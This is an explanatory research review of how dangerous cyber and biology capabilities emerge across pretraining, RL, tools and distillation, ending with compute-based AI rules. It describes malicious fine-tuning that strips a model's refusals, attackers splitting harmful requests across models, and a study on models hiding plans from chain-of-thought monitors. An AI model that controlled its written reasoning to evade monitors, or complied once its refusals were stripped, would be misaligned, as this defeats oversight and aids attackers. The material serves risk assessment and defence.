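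| Model | Before security training | After 486 real trajectories (CTF-Dojo) | After 9,464 simulated trajectories (Cyber-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

Training on 486 trajectories raised the largest model's score by 9.9 points. This was slightly more than the gain from quadrupling the model's size, as the untrained 32-billion-weight model scored 8.7 points higher than the untrained 8-billion-weight one. The largest model's score rose almost in a straight line as the team added trajectories, so more of them would probably have helped further. An AI company could easily afford security training on a far larger scale, which makes Millidge's hypothesis plausible.

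General ability still mattered a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that the team did not fine-tune, solved 37.2%, more than any of the fine-tuned models. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much security material its training included.

Neither experiment used RL. The Qwen models learned by imitating trajectories from other models, and the best of them only slightly outperformed the models it imitated. DeepSeek-V3, which supplied trajectories for both projects, solved 30.3% of the test challenges. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had no stronger hacking model for Mythos Preview to imitate, so imitation alone probably couldn't have taken it so far beyond earlier models. The experiments show that security training works on small models, but not that it could produce a jump like the one in the Firefox test.

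### Does coding skill carry over to hacking?

*Cyber-Zero* also tested models that other researchers had trained to repair software. These were worse at hacking than general models of the same size. With 32 billion weights, the software specialist solved 12.7% of the challenges, while a general model from the same family solved 23.2%. A specialist with 7 billion weights solved none. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills don't transfer to hacking.

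In Zhuo and colleagues' later results, the larger specialist solved 26.3% and the general model 27.9% after the same security training, which narrowed the gap between them from 10.5 points to 1.6. The smaller specialist caught up almost completely. The researchers found that it had been failing to follow basic instructions in the unfamiliar task, a problem that security training evidently corrected. The narrow software training seems to have made the models' hacking ability harder to bring out without destroying it, but it gave them no advantage. This is evidence against automatic transfer in small models, but it is weak evidence about a frontier model that has trained on many kinds of task and can follow instructions in unfamiliar software.

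A clean test would need a model that had never seen security material, and almost no such model exists. The thousands of published solutions used in *Cyber-Zero*, for example, were on the public web, so any large pretraining corpus could include them. Mythos Preview could have learned about hacking from such material in pretraining, not only from ordinary programming, and become able to use that knowledge when its coding and autonomy improved. That would still be consistent with Anthropic's explanation.

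Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week or so after announcing Mythos Preview. In its announcement of the model, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model was much better at coding than Opus 4.6, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that it was about the same at hacking. This is some evidence from a frontier developer that coding and hacking can improve at different rates.

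This does not clearly support either explanation. If hacking normally improves along with coding, Anthropic may have had to hold it back deliberately. If hacking depends mostly on security training, the company could have got the same result by leaving that training out. Anthropic has not said what it did or how Opus 4.7 would have performed otherwise.

### What Anthropic could disclose

A list of the task types that Anthropic used in mid-training and RL, with the share of compute spent on each, would answer the question most directly. The list would need to show whether any task rewarded the model for crashing a program, exploiting a flaw or capturing a flag, because "explicitly" could exclude some of these. Millidge's hypothesis would be wrong if there were no such tasks and much more likely if there were many, although those tasks might still have contributed little to the ability.

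Anthropic could also publish hacking scores for checkpoints from the end of pretraining, the end of mid-training and several points during RL, with many attempts at each task. If the base model occasionally wrote working exploits, that would show that RL had not created the ability from nothing. A sharp rise in scores during RL would show that the gain came in that stage, but it would fit both explanations, since RL on ordinary software tasks might also produce it.

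To measure how much the security tasks contributed, Anthropic would have to repeat post-training from the same checkpoint without them and compare the finished models. If the details are too sensitive to publish, outside reviewers could examine them in confidence, as they did with the research advances behind the model's overall gains.

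## Is a dangerous capability a combination of knowledge from one stage and skill from another?

Many dangerous capabilities probably do combine knowledge from one stage with skill from another. A harmful project usually needs specialist facts and the ability to carry out a long plan. A model may get most of the facts from pretraining and much of the ability from later stages. If so, no single stage supplies the dangerous capability. The public evidence fits this composition view fairly well, but it also shows that knowledge and skill don't divide neatly between stages, because better pretraining also improves skill and a model with a web browser can find missing facts after training has ended.

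### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a project takes 20 steps. Let K be the probability that a model has the knowledge the project needs, and let R be the probability that it carries out any one step correctly. If steps fail independently and one failure ruins the project, then

success = K × R²⁰.

Suppose that the right pretraining data raise K from 0.1 to 0.9, and that later training raises R from 0.90 to 0.98.

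| | Less skill (R = 0.90) | More skill (R = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge (K = 0.1) | 1% | 7% |
| Much knowledge (K = 0.9) | 11% | 60% |

The finished model is identical whether it gains the knowledge or the skill first, but the order changes how many points a before-and-after test attributes to each. If knowledge comes first, the success rate rises from 1% to 11% and then to 60%, and the test attributes 49 points to skill. If skill comes first, the test attributes only about 5 points to skill (the table is rounded) and 53 to knowledge.

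Removing a stage and retraining, the strongest test of what a stage contributes, doesn't solve the problem. Taking the skill away from the finished model lowers success by 49 points, and taking the knowledge away lowers it by 53. Those losses add up to more than 100 points, although the two stages together raised success by only 59. About 44 of the 59 points appear only when the model has both the skill and the knowledge, and each test attributes all 44 to whichever stage it removes.

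One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each contribution over every possible order. Knowledge adds 10 points if it comes first and 53 if it comes second, which averages to about 32. Skill adds 5 points if it comes first and 49 if it comes second, which averages to about 27. The two shares add up to the total, but they are an accounting convention. A developer who wants to know what would happen without the skill training needs the 49 points that skill adds once the model has the knowledge, rather than skill's average share of 27.

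Knowledge multiplies the success rate by 9 and skill multiplies it by 5.5, regardless of which is added first. These ratios stay the same only because the toy formula is a pure product, and success in real projects is unlikely to follow such a formula.

The importance of skill depends heavily on the length of the project. For a one-step task, a knowledgeable model would succeed 81% of the time with less skill and 88% with more, so success would depend almost entirely on knowledge. Repeated attempts can compensate for low skill but not for missing knowledge. Given 20 attempts at the long project, the knowledgeable but unreliable model has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The skilled model with little knowledge never gets above 10%, however many attempts it makes, because if it lacks the facts, it lacks them every time. As with pass@k, extra attempts help only an attacker who can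 recognise which one worked.

### Knowledge without enough skill

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a real example of models that know a good deal about hacking but can't complete an attack. Meta tested its coding model, Code World Model (CWM), against three other open models. The knowledge test used the cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The practical tests included Cybench, a set of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, and ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge and machine.

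| Model | Knowledge questions | Cybench challenges solved | Machines fully broken into | Average share of steps completed on the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 17.5% | 0 of 10 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 25.0% | 0 of 10 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 25.0% | 0 of 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 27.5% | 0 of 10 | 41.9% |

None of the models fully broke into a machine, even though the testers told them what kinds of flaws to look for. When a model failed a step, the testers gave it the correct result so it could try the next one. Meta attributes the failures to the difficulty of keeping track of a long task and building on earlier steps.

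Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the knowledge questions and lowest on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b did the reverse. On the practice machines, where hints let a model continue after a failure, the two models with the most knowledge completed the most steps. These results are roughly what the composition view predicts, but four models are too few to establish it, and the best and worst models on Cybench differed by only four challenges. Safety training may also have lowered some scores, since gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out.

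The result doesn't show a lasting limit. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, had already completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack when Meta's report appeared.

### Adding the ingredients late

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but not build one like it from scratch.

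The team first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. For biology, the team then used RL to train the model on a mixture of biology tasks with access to a web browser. For cyber offence, the team used RL to train it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in an isolated computing environment, also with a browser. The baseline for both was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. For biology, the team also tested three leading open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

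The biology scores rose substantially. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the team had built training data specifically for that skill. The team did not modify the other open models in the same way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them.

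The cyber training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be noise. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in either field.

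Wallace and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, neither of which helped with hacking. Removing refusals only uncovers knowledge and skill the model already has, while the browser supplies facts on demand. In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, and the modified one didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Browsing turned up something that advanced the task only 4% of the time.

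The model's main weakness in the cyber tests was general agentic skill. It wasted time on slow commands, made errors in calling tools, ignored hints and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Narrow training late in the process, on 264 security challenges, failed to supply this skill to this model, perhaps because it had already had extensive RL as an agent and had little left to learn from them. Fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model did not help either. But other developers have reported much larger gains from agent trajectories, which suggests that late training can supply this skill in other cases.

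Repeated attempts partly substituted for skill, as in the toy example. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of an open-source program for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The study provides less evidence about adding missing knowledge to the weights. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in that way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models performed about equally well on biology tests. But half of a large biology collection may still contain most of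 the important facts, so this is weak evidence about filters that remove a subject almost completely. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed. They acknowledge that doing so might have added more than RL did, because many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge of the world.

### The same model with tools

If a harmful project needs both facts and skill, giving a model tools should help most with questions whose answers it can't recall. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) tests four language models on harmless biology questions, first answering directly and then using agent software that lets them carry out an analysis. With the software, the best model, GPT-5.5, improved from 64.75% to 75.00% on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On questions that depend on biological databases, the average score of the four models rose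 from 3.13% to 27.60%.

Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the gain came from access to information and tools. Skill in using that access still mattered. With identical software, the database scores ranged from 20.90% for GLM-5.2 to 37.20% for GPT-5.5. Stored facts probably explain little of that range, because the models did so badly without tools. The paper attributes the better results to stronger retrieval and more reliable completion of the workflow.

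A browser thus breaks one assumption of the toy model, that knowledge and skill are independent. Suppose a model that lacks a fact can find it 80% of the time. The chance of having the knowledge becomes

K′ = K + (1 − K) × 0.8,

so 0.1 becomes 0.82 and 0.9 becomes 0.98. At the higher level of skill, success is then 55% for the model with little stored knowledge and 65% for the model with much. Without search, the same two models succeeded 7% and 60% of the time. Filtering the pretraining data would cost the attacker 53 points in one case and only 11 in the other.

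That calculation assumes that the facts are public and that the model recognises the right ones. It also leaves out the steps that a real search adds, each of which can fail. *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark of biology research tasks, gives some idea of how much such demands matter. Its questions require open answers and often require the model to find the relevant source or work from a file. Frontier models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the corresponding parts of an older, easier version.

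### Does pretraining supply skill as well?

Research on reasoning suggests that pretraining contributes skill as well as knowledge, contrary to the simplest version of the composition view, which assigns knowledge to pretraining and skill to everything afterwards. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenAI's models perform when they may not write out their reasoning before answering. This ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning that it became better at predicting text during pretraining. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), which reviews the published evidence, also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written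 reasoning.

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity, which weakens this kind of correlation as evidence. Still, a better predictor probably gains more than facts, because predicting the next line of a proof or a program well requires some of the skill needed to write it.

The toy model can accommodate this. Suppose pretraining raises K from 0.1 to 0.9 and R from 0.90 to 0.94, and RL then raises R to 0.98. The success rate rises from 1% to 26% after pretraining and to 60% after RL. Pretraining now accounts for 25 percentage points of the gain, up from 10, and RL accounts for 34, where skill training previously accounted for 49.

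Wang and colleagues also found that RL and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Evading a monitor that reads this reasoning may therefore combine two abilities. A model that can do more without written reasoning has less need to write down a harmful plan, and a model that can control its written reasoning can leave the plan out. The two abilities seem to draw on different parts of training. Wang and colleagues caution that both are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

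#### A dispute about perplexity

A public disagreement in November 2026 somewhat resembles the problem of order in the toy example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods used to build AI systems are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He proposes that developers use base-model perplexity as a shared safety measure, and he published OpenAI's own figures.

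Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that perplexity measures only pretraining and so leaves out at least half of what matters. According to the published figures, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length.

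In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. If pretraining and post-training multiply each other's effects, post-training would have looked decisive in the earlier period because it was the stage that changed, while pretraining would look decisive now because strong post-training multiplies the effect of each pretraining improvement. Pachocki and Mowshowitz could then both be right about the history and still disagree about which stage deserves the credit.

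OpenAI measured perplexity on a small sample from its own code, so its figures provide little direct evidence about knowledge of biology. Changes in how models divide text into tokens may also affect the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact.

### When one ingredient is enough

The main objection to the composition view is that some hazards require only knowledge or only skill from the model. A trained scientist who is missing a single fact doesn't need an AI agent that can carry out 20 steps. An attacker who already has a detailed plan may only need a model that can carry it out reliably. The filtering experiments also showed that a person can paste information the model lacks into the prompt.

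This is a good objection to the claim that a dangerous *model* must have both knowledge and skill. It only slightly weakens the claim that a dangerous *project* needs both, because in each case the user supplies what the model lacks. In the toy example, a gain in the model's knowledge raises the figure from 7% to 60% if an expert user brings the higher level of skill, and a gain in the model's skill raises it from 11% to 60% if the user is already well informed.

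How much a model helps therefore depends on who is using it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people acting alone mainly gain information and help with problems, but are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, which lets them turn better information into real capacity. States gain relatively less because they start with more, but even a small gain by a state could matter more.

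Physical work is a third ingredient, which no training stage gives a language model directly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes between what people learn from AI and what it helps them do in the laboratory, and describes a small pilot study of people with no laboratory experience. In the toy model, if a novice's laboratory work succeeded only 5% of the time, the overall chance of success with the best version of the language model would be 3%. But good instructions could raise that 5%, so this ingredient isn't independent of the language model either.

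Hacking has no such barrier, and public sources already supply many of the facts, so it may be the hazard that comes closest to depending on skill alone. A short task that requires a rare fact depends mostly on knowledge. The composition view is most useful between these extremes, for long projects that require specialist facts, when the user can't provide everything else.

### What a test after one stage can miss

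Suppose a developer in the toy example treats any success rate above 20% as dangerous. A model with much knowledge and less skill would pass the developer's test at 11%, and a model with little knowledge and more skill would pass at 7%. Adding skill to the first or knowledge to the second raises its success rate to 60%. The developer couldn't tell from the earlier score that the next stage would have an effect several times larger than the last one did.

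A knowledge test alone has the opposite problem, because it would give the first of those models about 90% and overstate what the model can do at that point. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and human experts scored only 21.1% on its text-only questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. *ABC-Bench* (2026) similarly argues for testing whole biology tasks, since models can now use software tools and run programs.

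Evaluators can learn more from an early checkpoint by supplying the knowledge or skill it lacks. An open-book test puts harmless stand-ins for the missing facts in the prompt. In the toy example, a filtered model with the higher level of skill would score 7% on the ordinary test and 67% on the open-book one, and the gap shows how much depends on the filter. Missing skill is harder to supply, but evaluators can score each step separately and give the model the correct result whenever it fails, as Meta did. They can then estimate how the overall success rate would change if later training made each step more reliable. At R = 0.90, the knowledgeable model would reach a 60% success rate if each step became only eight percentage points more reliable.

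Such estimates are fragile, because small errors in R grow over 20 steps and real steps don't fail independently. Separate tests can also mislead, as when Qu's models used an operation inside a complete solution but failed when asked to perform it alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separately measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and reporting results for different kinds of user. Evaluators would still need to test the whole task to find out how these parts combine.

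Even a thorough test of the finished model covers only that model. Wallace and colleagues point out that an attacker can break a harmful request into parts that look safe and send them to a closed model. An attacker could use the same approach to combine two models, using one to provide the facts and another to carry out the plan, even if each had passed its own test.

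## What does distillation carry from one model to another?

An attacker can combine two models by passing work between them, but a developer can combine them permanently through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation can pass on skills, knowledge and the tendency to refuse, but only as far as the teacher's outputs reveal them. The student can therefore gain an ability that its own training would never have produced, while missing some of the teacher's knowledge that the outputs don't show.

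### Three ways to teach a student

The simplest form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's written outputs. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them, as in any supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training on trajectories from older agents is the same kind of distillation. The method requires only the teacher's text, so a company can apply it to a rival's model that it can query but not download.

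Probability matching uses more of what the teacher computes. Before writing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a written answer shows only the one it picked. In probability matching, both models read the same text, and training reduces the difference between their predictions:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ P_T(v | cₜ) · log [ P_T(v | cₜ) / P_S(v | cₜ) ].

Here cₜ is the text before position t, v runs over the whole vocabulary, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly.

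Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. The loss at that position is about 0.16, and training moves probability from the first word to the second. A single answer written by the teacher has the first word 60% of the time, and training on it then raises the student's probability for that word, which is already too high. These errors cancel over many samples, so training on written answers moves the student toward much the same result but needs more text. Matching probabilities usually requires the teacher's weights, because companies that sell access to a model seldom return all of its probabilities.

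In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and the teacher then grades it by giving the probabilities it would have assigned at each point. The student thus gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. The developers of Beam, an open-weight model released by the company Reflection in November 2026, reverse the roles of the two models in the loss:

Σᵥ P_S(v | cₜ) · log [ P_S(v | cₜ) / P_T(v | cₜ) ],

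averaged over the tokens in the student's attempts. This version is especially hard on tokens that the student favours and the teacher considers very unlikely.

In on-policy distillation, as in RL, the student learns from its own attempts. But it can learn even when every attempt fails, because the teacher's probabilities still differ from its own. In principle, a good teacher could therefore get a student past the point where RL alone stalls because no attempt earns a reward.

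### Whose training created the ability?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale RL, along with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, without further RL. The version with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with RL for more than 10,000 updates.

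As with trajectories from older agents, someone who tested only the small model would attribute its gain to fine-tuning and miss the earlier RL on R1, which has 671 billion weights. The small model's own training run doesn't include the compute used for that RL, and a later section covers whether rules count it. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how the ability arose.

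Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both were given many attempts, but they did not see this with distillation. They compared a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights to the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled version stayed clearly ahead even with a large number of attempts, so it could solve problems that the base model could not solve in that many attempts.

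This is good evidence that a student can acquire solutions outside its own range, but it doesn't show that RL created them in the teacher. R1 is about 90 times the student's size and had its own large pretraining run, which may already have made those solutions possible. Comparing students trained on R1's outputs with students trained on the rare successes of R1's base model would settle this.

Later results show that training a student model on a teacher's text doesn't always improve it. Training Olmo 3 on more of Qwen3-32B's reasoning made it worse. Beam's developers found that fine-tuning it on written answers, including answers from both of its teachers, did not bring it up to the teachers' level, so they used on-policy distillation to close the gap.

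### Leaving a capability behind

A student may also fail to learn something its teacher could do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to make unlearning harder to reverse. The filtering experiments showed that unlearning usually only hides knowledge, which a little fine-tuning can bring back.

Researchers trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second on only the English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students ended up predicting text almost exactly as the English-only model did. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the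 English-only model. The result was the same with arithmetic, where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

The two students behaved alike and differed only in what they could regain, so tests of capability can miss this kind of difference. The experiment also shows that the student's starting point matters as much as the teacher.

A developer who wants to remove a subject usually doesn't have a model trained without it. Lee and colleagues therefore used three existing unlearning methods to suppress the skill in teacher models, then distilled each teacher into a student model that started with random weights. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The distillation data included Korean text, but the students learned little from it because they were trained to match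 the teacher's deliberately useless predictions rather than the actual next word.

The result also depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the unwanted operations. The teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% and 6.8% respectively, and its students were less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) reports that when an aggressive unlearning method had badly damaged a teacher's general ability, distilling all of the teacher's behaviour produced a student that had lost general knowledge and still hadn't properly unlearned the subject.

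Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them through distillation:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the original model to erase. More damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute of retraining, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

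The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the method slowed relearning of the biology and cyber questions in WMDP. It also lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

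### Two teachers and one student

A developer can use distillation to combine abilities on purpose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection did this for Beam with two separately trained experts. The agentic expert had a short round of supervised fine-tuning, on examples from an earlier version of the company's model, followed by very large-scale RL on mathematics, science, software, web search and office work. The alignment expert had its own fine-tuning and RL on helpfulness, safety and conversation.

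The student started from the mid-trained checkpoint. Reflection fine-tuned it on both experts' data and on answers the experts wrote, then began on-policy distillation. In each update, the student made 8 attempts at each of 512 tasks, and one teacher graded each attempt. The agentic expert graded coding, science and search, and the alignment expert graded safety and conversation. For tasks such as following instructions or working with long documents, the system chose one of the two experts at random with equal probability. The student received no reward for solving a task, so everything it learned in this stage came from the teachers' probabilities.

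| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro: repairing software | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE: software engineering | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026: competition mathematics | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR: reasoning over long inputs | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| τ³ Banking: tool use | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |

A dash marks a teacher that did not supervise that kind of task. The student roughly matched its teachers, and did better than either on some tests where both contributed. A record of the student's last stage would show no RL on software, but its skill at repairing software depends heavily on the RL used to train one of its teachers.

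Safety behaviour carried over less completely. During RL, the alignment expert became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, both relative to its starting score. Distillation then lowered the refusal score by 4.4% and raised the score on harmless requests by 9.9%. The finished model therefore kept less than half of the improvement in refusals, but also lost most of the excess caution.

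Reflection also worried that the student might behave like one teacher or the other depending on how a prompt looked, so it tested the student on hard reasoning problems placed inside ordinary conversations. The student still reasoned well, but models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. This suggests that a safety teacher's influence could be weakest in technical work, where misuse for cyber offence would occur.

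Beam's student started from a fully pretrained model, so Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that training it on a teacher's refusals would not remove what it already knew. Distillation keeps a capability out of a student only if the student didn't already have it.

### Accusations between companies

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Just Security reports that OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and later in a letter to US senators and a threat report. These figures count exchanges, each of which is one request to Claude and its reply.

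| Announced in 2026 | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | nearly 29 million, 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million, May to July |

The June figure comes from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). It covers a period that overlaps with the September figure for Alibaba, so the two can't be added. The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accuses seven Chinese laboratories in all.

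The campaigns mostly targeted agentic skill, coding and reasoning, which developers otherwise build through expensive later training. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers to provide rewards for RL. Claude would then influence the student model through its judgments, even if the student never imitated its writing.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, some of what those models gained in post-training came from Claude, and outsiders can't tell how much came from Alibaba's own RL instead.

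The counts are weak evidence of how much ability passed between the models, because they come from the accuser, which has a commercial interest, and because one agent session can take dozens of exchanges. But DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to transform several small models in 2025, so even the smaller campaigns could have mattered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor a US government advisory of 8 September measures how important distillation is to China's AI industry.

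The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times had not received an answer from Alibaba to its request for comment when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures.

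Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a separate dispute in July. The White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The reply was not a company statement. Fifteen days is far too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could be long enough for a last round of fine-tuning. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation.

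### Dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges

Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber offence, even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either. This is the most important claim for safety, but Anthropic gives no figures for it.

The claim is compatible with the experiments of Lee and colleagues, in which students didn't learn what was missing from their teachers' outputs. Those students started from random or damaged weights, while a rival company's model already has its own pretraining. It may know a good deal of virology but lack the skill to carry out a long plan. Training on exchanges about ordinary programming could then give it that skill, even if none of them mentioned a virus.

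Anthropic also says its safeguards do not transfer to such a model. This is certainly true of the separate classifiers that screen Claude's conversations, because they are not part of the model the student imitates. Claude's own refusals could transfer in part, as the alignment expert's did in Beam, but only if the rival trains on examples of them.

Researchers could test the claim about dangerous capabilities by distilling a frontier model into two students, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. Both would train on the same exchanges from the teacher, with every biology question removed. If only the student with ordinary pretraining became more capable in hazardous biology, it would have gained skill from the teacher and the facts from its own pretraining data. If both improved, either the exchanges contained more biology than they appeared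 to, or better reasoning let the filtered student work out some of the biology missing from its pretraining data.

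## What do laws and company policies count as one training run?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York add the computation a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) to that of pretraining, then compare the total with a threshold. None of them counts the computation used to train a teacher model, even if a student model learned its most dangerous ability from that teacher. The laws are less clear about a model that one company builds and another modifies. Company safety policies rely mainly on tests of what models can do, and Anthropic now assesses its models together, including at least one it has not released.

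### Why the rules measure computation

Lawmakers chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a way to pick out the most capable models without testing every model first. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that more compute generally produces a more capable model, that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and that an outsider can check it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold only to select models for closer examination, because compute is an imprecise guide to harm.

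For many language models, the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations per weight go into predicting a token and four into working out the update. Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

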